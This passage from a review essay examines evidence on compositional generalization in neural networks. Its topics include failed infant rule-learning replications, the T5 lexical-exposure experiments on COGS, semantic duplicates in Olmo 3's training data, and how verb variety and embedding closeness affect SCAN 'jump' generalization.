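Two later studies failed to replicate the finding about infants. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original recordings, and found no difference in looking time (*Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, 2022). Visser, Geambasu and colleagues analysed 650 infants aged five to twelve months from 30 laboratories and also found no effect (*ManyBabies 3*, 2026). Their data were about 30 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

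Visser and colleagues evened out the loudness, length and pitch of their syllables, which removed the kind of cue McClelland and Plaut suspected. Geambașu and colleagues used the original sounds, with any such cues intact, and also found no effect, so the two studies don't show that the cue produced the original result. These failed replications weaken the claim that seven-month-olds have a rule that networks lack. As Visser and colleagues acknowledge, the failures don't settle whether learning such patterns requires symbols.

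### Equality between random vectors

The task remains useful because whether two symbols are the same doesn't depend on what they mean. Geiger returned to it with Alexandra Carstensen, Michael Frank and Christopher Potts in *Relational Reasoning and Generalization Using Nonsymbolic Neural Networks*. They represented symbols as random vectors and tested networks on symbols that were not in the training data. The networks learned to judge whether two symbols were identical, and also learned ABA sequences from positive examples alone.

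A simple case shows why the choice of vectors matters. Let one unit of a network receive two symbols, **x** and **y**, and compute

$$h=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

where **u** and **v** are its weights. Suppose that training makes *h* zero whenever the two symbols are the same, so that (**u** + **v**)·**x** = 0 for every trained symbol. If each symbol has its own input unit, this makes the weights cancel only for the symbols that occurred in training. A new symbol uses weights that nothing has constrained, as in Marcus's experiments.

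If the symbols are instead random vectors with *n* continuous entries, any *n* of them will almost certainly span the whole space. The condition then forces **u** + **v** to be zero, so *h* becomes **u**·(**x** − **y**), which is zero for any identical pair, trained or not, and for almost no other pair.

Random vectors of this kind carry no meaning, so a new symbol has no useful closeness to the symbols seen in training. If the vectors are long and their entries average zero, most pairs are nearly at right angles. The unit succeeds because training covered every dimension, which is also why the linear network in Phillips's discussion could return a word it had never seen. The unit does rely on similarity, but the similarity is between its two input symbols, which is the relation the rule is about.

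### "Preserve pepper" and "preserve cucumber"

When a task combines words, it also matters whether the similarity is between single words or whole phrases. For *Compositional Generalization in a Graph-based Model of Distributional Semantics*, Mao, Huebner and Willits (2022) designed an artificial corpus around this difference. In the corpus, people preserve cucumbers and potatoes with vinegar, and berries and apples with a dehydrator. They also preserve peppers, but with no stated instrument. A model has to rank vinegar as the best candidate for peppers, a dehydrator second, and the other instruments lower.

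A compositional solution has two steps. The model uses "preserve" to narrow the choice to vinegar and the dehydrator, then selects vinegar because "pepper" is more like "cucumber" than "berry". The model could instead match "preserve pepper" as a whole to "preserve cucumber" and copy its instrument. This also gives the right answer if the model has learned to represent the two phrases alike, but nothing in its training guarantees that. In SCAN, the same shortcut would wrongly produce WALK WALK for "run twice". The compositional solution also uses similarity, but only to compare one part with another.

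Mao and colleagues also included an easier condition, in which the verb alone determines the instrument. For example, people always "grow" things with fertilizer. They compared a small transformer and a simple recurrent network with a graph built by joining the parse trees of the training sentences. The scores below are for foods that never appeared with an instrument in training.

| Model | Verb is enough | Verb and food both needed |
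|---|---|---|
| Graph of parse trees | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.40 | 0.06 |

All three models scored 1.00 on the pairings that training included. The graph's success is unsurprising, because Mao and colleagues gave it the parse trees and a procedure that scores the verb and the food separately and multiplies the results. The transformer's 0.43 is well above chance, since the corpus has 24 instruments and a random ranking would put the right two first and second, in the correct order, once in 552 tries. The transformer's score was also unstable. It was close to 1.00 while the researchers were tuning the model, then dropped when they retrained it on ten newly generated corpora.

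In a preliminary look at the networks' internal states, Mao and colleagues found that the transformer consistently grouped words like "pepper" with the other members of their category, while the recurrent network did not. The transformer had the closeness that the critics worry about, and had learned it from how the corpus used the words, but it still failed more than half the time. Closeness was not enough without a reliable way to combine it with what the verb contributed.

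## The argument that pretraining exposure is the real cause

A pretrained model has almost certainly seen the held-out word during pretraining, though critics and defenders of similarity both assume it hasn't. Kim and colleagues argue that this exposure makes such models look more systematic than they are. They tested T5, which was pretrained on C4, a huge collection of English web pages, and had the best published COGS score of any pretrained model at the time.

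Pretraining produces exposure and closeness together, but an experimenter can separate them by adding a new token to a model and giving it a copy of the vector for "dog". The token is then close to other animal nouns, although the model has never seen it. The model should handle the token well in new positions if closeness is what matters, but no better than any other new word if exposure is what matters.

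### "This is a slug"

In 1958 Jean Berko tested children's grammar with an invented creature. The experimenter said "This is a wug", then showed two of them, and the child had to finish "There are two …". A child who said "wugs" could not be repeating a plural from memory. Kim and colleagues imagine the same test with a slug. The child may well have heard "slugs" before, so the right answer would no longer be evidence of a rule. They think testing a pretrained model with "hedgehog" has the same fault.

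Kim and colleagues argue that controlling the fine-tuning data is not enough, even though C4 contains English sentences but no COGS formulas. Controlling only that data would test whether a model can adapt to a new task in which some words appear in few contexts. The original tests measure whether knowing what "X saw Y" means is enough to understand "Y saw X" without ever having come across it. Pretraining text that contains "Y saw X" gives the model evidence about that sentence, even with no formula attached.

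Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, are less concerned about pretraining. They discuss a structural case in COGS where phrases such as "beside the table" modify only objects in the training set but modify subjects in the test. The training set is equally consistent with a language in which such phrases cannot modify subjects, and networks without pretraining score about zero. On ReCOGS, a revision of COGS with different formulas, the pretrained model T5-base scored 76%. Jabbar and colleagues say that pretraining supplied the missing evidence and that the task still tests compositional generalization. This is a reasonable defence of the task as a measure of what the model knows about English, but not as a measure of what it can infer from the COGS examples.

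### "Hedgehog", "bahufowu" and new tokens

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of exposure by fine-tuning T5-base on altered versions of COGS. T5-base had been pretrained on about a trillion tokens of C4. In one set of versions, they replaced each held-out word with an invented string in both the sentence and its formula, so that "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu". They tried strings of 7 to 14 letters and of 15 to 29 letters, made either of random letters or of alternating consonants and vowels, and searched C4 to confirm that none of them occurred there. T5 splits each string into fragments that already have embeddings from pretraining.

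In the other versions, Kim and colleagues replaced each held-out word with a single new token, 21 in all, and gave each token its own new vector, called a novel embedding. They tried three starting points for these vectors: random numbers, the average of all existing embeddings plus a little noise, and vectors that T5's vocabulary includes but its pretraining never used.

A low score on these versions could mean that the model struggles with an unfamiliar word in any position. To check this, Kim and colleagues wrote a second test, Test-Lex, with 12,000 new sentences that keep each held-out word in the kind of context it had in training. If training included "The hedgehog ate the cake", Test-Lex might include "The hedgehog ate the donut". A model that does well on Test-Lex but badly on the main test can handle the held-out words only in familiar kinds of context.

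The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The second column covers the full test. The third leaves out the structural cases, which make up a seventh of the test and on which T5-base scores only 5% even with real words.

| Held-out words | Full test | Lexical cases only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
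| Novel embeddings, random start | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| Novel embeddings, average start | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Novel embeddings, unused vectors | 6% | 7% | 40% |

Kim and colleagues call the drop from 83% "overestimation due to uncontrolled lexical exposure". By their count, the drop is 14 to 19 points with invented strings and about 51 points with the best novel embeddings. The models had learned the training examples containing the new tokens perfectly, and about 97% of their answers to the lexical cases contained at least one new token. So T5 could write the new tokens, but it usually got the formula wrong.

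### Familiar words or familiar positions?

The slug comparison suggests that T5 did well with "hedgehog" because the word had appeared as an object in its pretraining data. If so, replacing the word should lower accuracy most when it appears in a new position. But with invented strings, accuracy fell about as much on Test-Lex, where the positions are familiar, as on the lexical cases of the main test, where they are new. For all four kinds of string, accuracy was slightly higher on the new positions, by 0.3 to 5.6 points. The two tests contain different sentences, so a difference of a few points means little, but there is no sign that new positions were harder.

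These results are consistent with T5 benefiting from earlier exposure to the words themselves. COGS is designed to show the model "hedgehog" only once, but T5 had already seen it many times in pretraining. Without that familiarity, T5 makes more mistakes everywhere. The exposure argument is therefore right that the score on real words overstates how well T5 learns from one example, but these results don't show that T5 was recalling the withheld construction from memory.

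Novel embeddings give the opposite pattern. When these were randomly initialized, T5 scored 79% on Test-Lex, as well as it did with invented strings, but only 37% on the lexical cases in new positions. Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that unfamiliar words alone cannot explain this result. But T5 had never seen the invented strings either, so lexical exposure can't explain why it did so much worse with the new tokens. Kim and colleagues note that the only difference is how the model represents the words. Exposure can therefore account for at most 14 to 19 points of the drop, and the label "overestimation due to uncontrolled lexical exposure" does not accurately describe the rest.

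Exposure isn't sufficient for success either. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* includes scores on SCAN's "jump" split for T5 and for BART, another model pretrained on English. Both must have seen "jump" in many sentences. T5 scored 95%, but BART scored only 0.4%, which is no better than networks without pretraining. On COGS, BART scored 79%, close to T5's 83%, so whether exposure helps seems to depend on the combination of model and task.

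### A trillion tokens of pretraining

To test whether pretraining caused the failure with novel embeddings, Kim and colleagues pretrained a smaller model, T5-small, on varying amounts of text before fine-tuning it. They started all the new tokens from random vectors.

| Tokens of pretraining | Full test | Lexical cases only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| 1 million | 68% | 79% | 83% |
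| 5 million | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| 25 million | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| 50 million | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 100 million | 79% | 92% | 94% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| 1 trillion (the released model) | 28% | 33% | 80% |

The fully pretrained model did far worse than the same network with no pretraining. Kim and colleagues call this inverse scaling, where more data makes performance worse. But the trend is uneven. Accuracy falls up to 50 million tokens of pretraining, jumps to its highest value at 100 million, and then falls again. The rank correlation between the amount of pretraining and accuracy is −0.29 (p = .07), which is not significant at the usual .05 threshold.

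Even that weak correlation depends on the last row. Without the trillion-token model, the rank correlation of the other seven averages is only about 0.04. That model also learned from C4, while Kim and colleagues trained the smaller ones themselves on Wikipedia and stopped when performance on a development set no longer improved. The experiment has no model between a billion and a trillion tokens, so it can't show where the damage begins or whether the amount of text caused it.

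Kim and colleagues put more weight on the gap between Test-Lex and the lexical cases, which grows with pretraining (r = 0.45, p < .01). This gap is the better measure because it isolates the difficulty of new positions. But it is between 2 and 8 points for the first seven models and 48 points for the last, the released T5-small. Something about that model makes new tokens fail in new positions, and the evidence that this gets gradually worse with more pretraining is weak.

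### Why the average embedding did worst

The average embedding scored 6%, against 32% for a random start. Measured by total squared distance, the average is closer to the vocabulary as a whole than any other starting point. Its low score therefore counts against the idea that closeness to existing words in general helps a model generalize.

The critics have in mind closeness to related words, such as other animal nouns, and this result doesn't count against that. The average lies in the middle of nouns, verbs, punctuation marks and word fragments, so it gives the model no information about which of these the new token is. None of the three starting points was designed to place the new token near related words. The study doesn't include the experiment that would separate exposure from closeness, which is to start the replacement for "hedgehog" near "dog" and "cat".

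A second problem with the average start is that it puts all the new tokens in nearly the same place, whether they stand for nouns, names or verbs. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) added thousands of tokens for catalogue items to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. When all the tokens started at the average, fine-tuning did not fully separate them. Chen and colleagues then trained only the new vectors, on pairs of tokens and descriptions, before fine-tuning the whole model. On a recruitment dataset, this raised the precision of the top five results by 22% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A method that added language tasks during fine-tuning, without the extra first stage, raised it by 6%.

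If the model can hardly tell some tokens apart, that would explain many wrong formulas in COGS. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues added noise to the average and T5 learned every training example that contained a new token. T5 did just as badly with the unused vectors, and the study doesn't show whether those were close together.

A new vector may also fit its one training example too narrowly, since T5 trained on that example about 400 times. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes new tokens that stand for concepts, and reports that they were notably more robust in varied sentences after training on several templates instead of one. The tokens trained on several templates also had about ten times as many training steps, so the variety may not explain all of the improvement. The starting vectors hardly matter when there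 is far more training data than COGS provides. In *SambaLingo* (2024), which adapts a language model to new languages, the choice of starting vectors had minimal effect on accuracy after 10 billion tokens of further training.

New vectors can work in a pretrained network. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) trained only the vectors of new tokens and left the rest of each model unchanged. The models then used the tokens correctly in a broad range of new contexts. One token, "thax", stood for the thing being sprayed or loaded, like "paint" in "spray paint on the wall". Its vector ended up closer to those of mass nouns that suit this role than to those of count nouns that name places. The models acquired this closeness to the right category without any earlier exposure to the token. The study doesn't show that the vector's position caused the success.

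Jabbar and colleagues tested this more directly on small networks with no pretraining, which rules out earlier exposure. Their training set included the name "Paula" only as an isolated entry with its formula, while other names also appeared in sentences. When "Paula" had the usual formula for a name, the networks handled it correctly as a subject 92% of the time. When it had a formula shaped like that of an intransitive verb, accuracy fell to 3%. With "Paula" as an object, accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. The average cosine similarity between the networks' representations of "Paula" and of the other names also fell, from 0.068 to 0.009.

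So a clue about a word's category can determine the result independently of exposure. The cosines are harder to interpret, because even when the network succeeded, the cosine between "Paula" and the typical name was only 0.068, which means they were nearly at right angles. The altered formula also gives "Paula" the wrong meaning, so the network's failure may be a reasonable result of bad training data. In a third condition, "Paula" kept its usual formula but no names appeared as subjects in the training set, and accuracy on subjects fell to 22%. A clue about category therefore helps only if other words in that category have appeared in the same position during training.

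### Evidence from newer models

T5 dates from 2020 and is far less capable than current models, so its 6% and 32% are not reliable estimates of how a current model would do. Later studies have used related substitutions on newer models, but with different tasks, and they agree only in part.

*Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaces verbs such as "manage" with pseudo-words such as "blicke" in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy generally dropped, substantially in one task, but the trends across conditions stayed the same. The paper concludes that pretraining data did not affect its results. This conclusion is fair for the comparisons between conditions, but the drop in accuracy is the overestimation that Kim and colleagues describe.

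The difference between strings and novel embeddings has a rough parallel in Qwen-2.5, a family of models from 2024. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025), models trained on logic problems written with pseudowords did about as well with pseudowords they had never seen, but significantly worse with symbols such as "x2435". The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 58% on the symbols after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% after training designed to teach it how to learn. These symbols consist of familiar characters, so they aren't novel embeddings, but here too the form of the new word mattered more than its novelty.

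Models' scores drop more on tests closer to Berko's. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4 and Gemini struggled to build Turkish and Finnish words from invented roots, and did sharply worse as the words became more complex. When *DecompSR* (2025) replaced the English in simple spatial puzzles with nonsense words, GPT-4o fell from 99% to 37% and the reasoning model o4-mini from 99% to 51%. The models had to work out the vocabulary from five examples in the prompt, so the drops reflect the difficulty of decoding as well as the loss of familiar words. Newer models had also replaced all of these by the end of 2026.

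Researchers now often treat exposure as a reason for caution. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that Llama 2 generalized better than a transformer without pretraining but, citing Kim and colleagues, did not conclude that Llama 2 was better at composition. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words in all three of its experiments to rule out memorization.

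### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Invented words control a model's exposure to single words, but the model may still have seen whole test items in different wording, called semantic duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, a recent model. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample (about 260 gigabytes) of the pretraining data.

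One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The test task is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training data includes the task of finding the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem is a special case of the second, although the two share almost no wording.

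Spiesberger and colleagues used a separate embedding model to find the training texts closest to each test item, then had a language model judge which were true duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters, which mostly look for matching strings of text, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates, even when combined.

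Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the test items in embedding space. The benchmarks were MBPP, MuSR (here, murder mysteries that take several steps of reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). Each had a control benchmark from a related area: HumanEval for MBPP, TrueDetective for MuSR and ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic. A range in the table covers several versions of a condition.

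| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**: none | – | 66% | 28% |
| Exact duplicates | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| Embedding neighbours | – | 65–69% | 25–27% |
| **ZebraLogic**: none | – | 37% | 50% |
| Exact duplicates | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| Semantic duplicates | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
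| Embedding neighbours | – | 23% | – |
| **MBPP**: none | – | 46% | 55% |
| Exact duplicates | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |
| Embedding neighbours | – | 49% | 53% |

Embedding neighbours did not clearly help on any of the three benchmarks, and they hurt performance on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains from duplicates. This favours exposure over closeness, but the neighbours were often not very near. The highest cosine similarity for MuSR was only about 0.4, and most of ZebraLogic's neighbours were much easier puzzles. MBPP offers the fairest comparison, although Olmo 3 had already seen semantic duplicates of all its items. The cosines also compare whole passages, using a different model's embeddings, so they are weak evidence about whether lying near "dog" helps a model with "hedgehog".

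Simple memorization of the duplicates doesn't explain the gain on MuSR either, because accuracy rose as much on the unseen half as on the half with duplicates. The model had learned something about how to solve these mysteries that applied to others generated by the same procedure. Some of the gain may also come from the worked solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them in a related run, accuracy was about 4 or 5 points lower.

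The gains mostly failed to carry over to the control benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, but the controls are weak evidence for it. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions. Only one control, HumanEval, closely resembles its benchmark, MBPP, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. ZebraLogic has a further problem, because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half its items.

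A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given MBPP item, and applied that rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three models that had not been instruction-tuned, with and without the duplicates. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates were more accurate on unseen items, by 11 points for Olmo 3, 10 for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse late in training. Exact copies did not improve Olmo 3's accuracy on unseen items, but they helped both Qwen models about as much as reworded ones did.

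## Does closeness to known words decide whether a rule is applied?

A network trained only on SCAN has had no earlier exposure to its words, so such exposure can't explain how the network does on "jump". This makes SCAN a good test for an effect of closeness. The early results seem to show one, since networks failed on "jump" and its embedding was far from those of all the other verbs. Later work raised the score but also brought the embedding closer to the others, so it is unclear whether the closeness caused the improvement.

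### "Turn left" at 90%, "jump" at 1%

Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network. When they withheld "turn left", the best design translated 90.3% of the test commands correctly, compared with 1.2% for the best design when they withheld "jump".

They attribute the gap to the output, because the network had seen LTURN in longer sequences but had not seen JUMP in them. Even the 90% doesn't seem to come from applying a rule. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, the network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

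Lake and Baroni then looked for the training commands whose representations in the network were most similar to those of "run" and "jump". They measured similarity as the cosine between the network's states after it had read each whole command.

| Command | Nearest training commands |
|---|---|
| "run" | "look" (0.73), "walk" (0.65), "walk after run" (0.55) |
| "jump" | "run" (0.15), "walk" (0.13), "turn right" (0.12) |
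| "run twice" | "look twice" (0.72), "run twice and look opposite right thrice" (0.65) |
| "jump twice" | "walk and walk" (0.19), "run and walk" (0.16) |

The two nearest neighbours of "jump" are verbs of the right kind, but neither is very close to it. In the random split, where training includes longer commands containing "jump", the neighbours of "jump" resemble those of "run". Lake and Baroni conclude that the network doesn't extend "twice" to "jump" because it never links "jump" to the other verbs.

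That guess is reasonable but unproven, because the table shows only that distance and failure occur together. Both could have come from training data with almost no examples of how "jump" combines with other words. When Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy rose gradually, to 38% with 8 of them, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. They argue that a system with a rule would have improved all at once.

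Patel and colleagues tested the output-based explanation by replacing JUMP with WALK everywhere, so that "jump" and "walk" had the same translation. A transformer then scored almost perfectly, and they concluded that a familiar output makes the task easy. But after this change, a network that can't tell the two words apart will also translate "jump twice" correctly, as WALK WALK. Closeness alone could therefore produce the same score.

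### One verb teaches "around right"

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, describe the "jump" failure as a problem of quickly learning a good embedding for a new word, and doubt that it is strictly a failure to combine words. To test combination alone, they withheld phrases instead of words, so every word in the test was thoroughly familiar. They used the network that had done best overall in the earlier study.

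| Withheld from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98% |
| "opposite right" after any verb | 48% |
| "right" directly after any verb, as in "run right" | 23% |
| "around right" after any verb | 2% |

In the top row, similarity worked well. Training used "jump" just as it used the other verbs, and the network learned "around right" from those verbs and applied it to "jump". Even when "around right" followed only one other verb in training, the network was close to perfect on "jump around right", though it needed many examples of that verb. Accuracy was about 70% with 64 examples and peaked at 512.

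The bottom row is harder to explain by similarity. "Left" and "right" occur in matching constructions everywhere else in the training data, which includes "around left" with every verb. If words that share contexts get similar representations, and rules carry over between similarly represented words, "around right" should have been easy. Loula and colleagues didn't measure how close the two words were, so the network may not have represented them similarly, but one of its errors suggests that it did. It could translate "jump right after walk around right", but when given "walk around right" alone, it made one of the four turns to the left. This is the same sort of error as answering "run twice" with WALK WALK.

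### More verbs, no more data

SCAN has only three verbs that behave exactly like "jump". Patel and colleagues suspected that this was too few, so they added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar. They kept the training set no larger than the original, so it had fewer examples of each verb as the number of verbs grew. "Jump" still appeared in training only as a bare command, and the test set did not change.

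Accuracy on "jump" rose with the number of verbs until transformers and an older recurrent design, the LSTM, were both nearly perfect. The variety of verbs mattered more than the amount of data. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original training set. Patel and colleagues added nine more held-out verbs to a version of the dataset with 100 ordinary verbs, and their best transformer scored 94.5% across all ten. It also learned "jump" when "jump twice" was the only training command that contained the word.

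Whether extra verbs helped depended on how training used them. In one version, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in 10 each, and the remaining 60% in only one each. The models struggled with this version despite its large vocabulary.

The pattern also appears in COGS, where training covers 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names for every held-out word of the same type. Patel and colleagues removed some of these words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, and accuracy on the held-out words fell. They think this partly explains why the same kinds of network do so much better on COGS's held-out words than on SCAN's.

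Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, got a smaller gain the same way. Adding fifteen verbs with names like "run0" raised a transformer's accuracy on "jump" from 3.5% to 64%. Without the extra verbs, the network left out JUMP and repeated an output from training in 80% of the test cases. For example, it could translate "jump left twice" as if the verb were "walk". In more than 63% of cases it also got the structure wrong.

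The network often makes the WALK WALK error even in the original setting, where "jump" is far from the other verbs, so closeness can't be the only cause. A network that has never produced JUMP as part of a longer sequence may fail to produce it there however it represents the word "jump".

### "Jump" moves towards the other verbs

Patel and colleagues measured the average distance between the embedding of "jump" and those of other verbs, whereas Lake and Baroni compared states for whole commands. As Patel and colleagues added verbs, this distance shrank by all three measures they used, including cosine. They suggest that a network is more likely to apply the same rules to a word whose embedding is near those of other verbs, but they call this only a possible reason for the improvement.

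The embedding of "jump" probably moved towards those of the other verbs because of changes in the rest of the network, since "jump" still appeared only by itself and had no new contexts to move it. Training on many verbs favours one general way of turning a verb's embedding into an action. The easiest way to get JUMP from "jump" is then to give the word a similar embedding. Patel and colleagues do not establish the cause.

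If this explanation is right, closeness is partly a *result* of the network learning a general procedure for verbs. The distance would then shrink as accuracy rose, even if distance had no effect on accuracy. The measurements can't show whether it does, because every added verb changed both the network and the position of "jump".

### Freezing the network

Another experiment by Patel and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original SCAN data, which has few verbs and shows "jump" only on its own. The transformer did very poorly on "jump" when this second stage updated the whole network, but its score was nearly perfect when the stage updated only the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the network's final state into actions.

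The data were the same in both versions, so the variety of verbs can't explain the difference. The frozen part of the network already contained a procedure that worked for 50 verbs. Training only had to find vectors for the new words that worked with that procedure, and one bare command was enough to do this for "jump". When all the parameters were trainable, the network could learn the new data in some other way that didn't extend to longer "jump" commands.

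Patel and colleagues suggest that freezing helps because the network only has to line up the new embeddings with the old ones. Their result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because they intervened on the network's weights and didn't control where training moved the embedding of "jump". The output layer could also change, and a better representation of JUMP might have mattered as much as a better one of "jump". The experiment does show that a procedure learned from some verbs can work for another that the network has seen only once.

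This result also affects how to interpret T5's failure on COGS when its held-out words had novel embeddings. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model with those embeddings in place. If such training can damage a procedure the model already has, a low score afterwards doesn't prove that the model never had it. Nobody has shown that this happened to T5, and the frozen transformer was a far smaller network.

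Ordinary networks that scored near zero on "jump" succeed on the same test, with the same single example of "jump", once other verbs give them enough evidence. Patel and colleagues therefore say that earlier work underestimated these networks by taking the near-zero scores to mean that they lack any tendency to apply a rule to a new word. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean the networks are as good as people, who can learn from far fewer words. Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which people managed a similar task with 14 training examples and only three ordinary primitives. They also grant that networks designed for such tasks have a stronger tendency to generalize.

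The correct answers contain JUMP, so the network must have distinguished "jump" from the neighbouring verbs while treating it as one of them. This answers an objection that a critic of held-out-word tests could argue, that the new score may be too high rather than the old one too low, because "jump" is near the other verbs whenever the score is high.

### Variety measured in bits

Perhaps variety alone decides whether a rule is applied, and closeness merely accompanies it. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) makes this idea precise. It uses a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two halves joined by "and" or "after". In commands with "and", one verb, say "jump", never appears in the first half during training but always does in the test. In commands with "after", the same applies to the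 second half. "Jump" is therefore common in training, but only in one half for each conjunction.

What they vary is the mix of verbs in the half where "jump" does appear. They measure it by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the share of commands that have verb *v* in that half. If the verb there is always "jump", *H* is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, *H* is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

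Accuracy rose with entropy for all three standard types of network tested. Accuracy did not depend on the amount of data, since a transformer did about as well with 3,000 different examples as with 6,000. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

Mixes of verbs with the same entropy can still lead to different scores. A mix of four verbs at 25% each has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does a mix in which "jump" makes up about 63% and each of the other seven verbs about 5%. The transformer scored around 80% with the four verbs and close to 100% with the eight. For that network, seeing every verb in the position at least sometimes mattered more than an even balance. The recurrent and convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern.

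Wold and colleagues also tested a network, designed by Gordon and others, that treats all verbs as interchangeable. It solved the task at every level of entropy, including zero. So variety isn't necessary if the verb class is built into the network, and variety may help an ordinary network only by teaching it that the verbs form a class. This result favours similarity as its defenders mean it, which is similarity of role. It provides little evidence about cosine similarity, because the network gets its interchangeable verbs from a list the researchers wrote by hand.

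Raising the entropy also increases the number of contexts that "jump" shares with the other verbs. At zero entropy, "jump" appears only in one half of the command and the other verbs only in the other half, so they share few contexts. Each increase in entropy puts more of the other verbs where "jump" occurs. Variety and shared contexts therefore increase together, and shared contexts tend to bring embeddings closer. The experiment is a controlled intervention on the data, but it can't show whether the effect depends on closer embeddings.

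### When two fragments can stand in for each other

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask how far a learner could get purely by swapping things that it has seen behave alike. In their simplest task, the input is three symbols and the output is one:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big)$$

Both *f*₁ and *f*₂ are random tables, so the symbols mean nothing and no shortcut is available. If the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have the same value under *f*₁, they give the same output with any third symbol. A learner isn't given *f*₁, but its data may show that both pairs give the same output when the third symbol is *e*. If the data also include the output for (a, b, g), the learner can substitute (c, d) for (a, b) and infer the output for (c, d, g).

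Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they have given the same result in at least *k* shared contexts and never a different one. The inputs that a learner can reach from its training data through such substitutions make up what they call the *k*-coverage of the data. (Studies of navigation on maps use "coverage" differently, for the share of primitives that training includes.)

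A GPT-2 network was trained from scratch on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. Its accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of shared contexts that supported the substitution. On inputs that no substitution could reach, accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50) however long training went on. In practice the network needed more than one shared context, although one would in principle have been enough for every test item, even with half the data.

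Inside the network, pairs with the same hidden value under *f*₁ had similar states, and they were grouped more tightly when more shared contexts supported their equivalence. The symbols are arbitrary, so the network must have learned this similarity from the task. Since the amount of evidence affected both the grouping and the accuracy, this is another correlation between the two.

The definition also shows how SCAN differs from such tasks. Substitution requires two words to give identical results in some shared context, and "jump" and "walk" never do. Training on more verbs doesn't change this, so substitution alone can't produce the right output for "jump twice". Networks that get it right after training on many verbs must be doing something more, and Chang and colleagues allow for other mechanisms. When Patel and colleagues made "jump" mean WALK, however, the two words gave the same result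 as bare commands, so substitution could then handle "jump" in longer commands.

Whole combinations can also be equivalent. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply chains of functions to strings of letters. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most common letter. If a string's most common letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and then returning the most common letter gives the same output as applying those two functions in the reverse order.

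Transformers trained only on the final results seemed to handle new chains of functions well when the outputs of many of those chains matched those of a training chain. When Pruthi and colleagues put all matching chains on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to nearly zero. This split was strict, since they counted two chains as matching if their outputs agreed on just 1% of inputs. Still, the transformers had seen every function in the test during training, and they almost never combined them correctly in the new chains.

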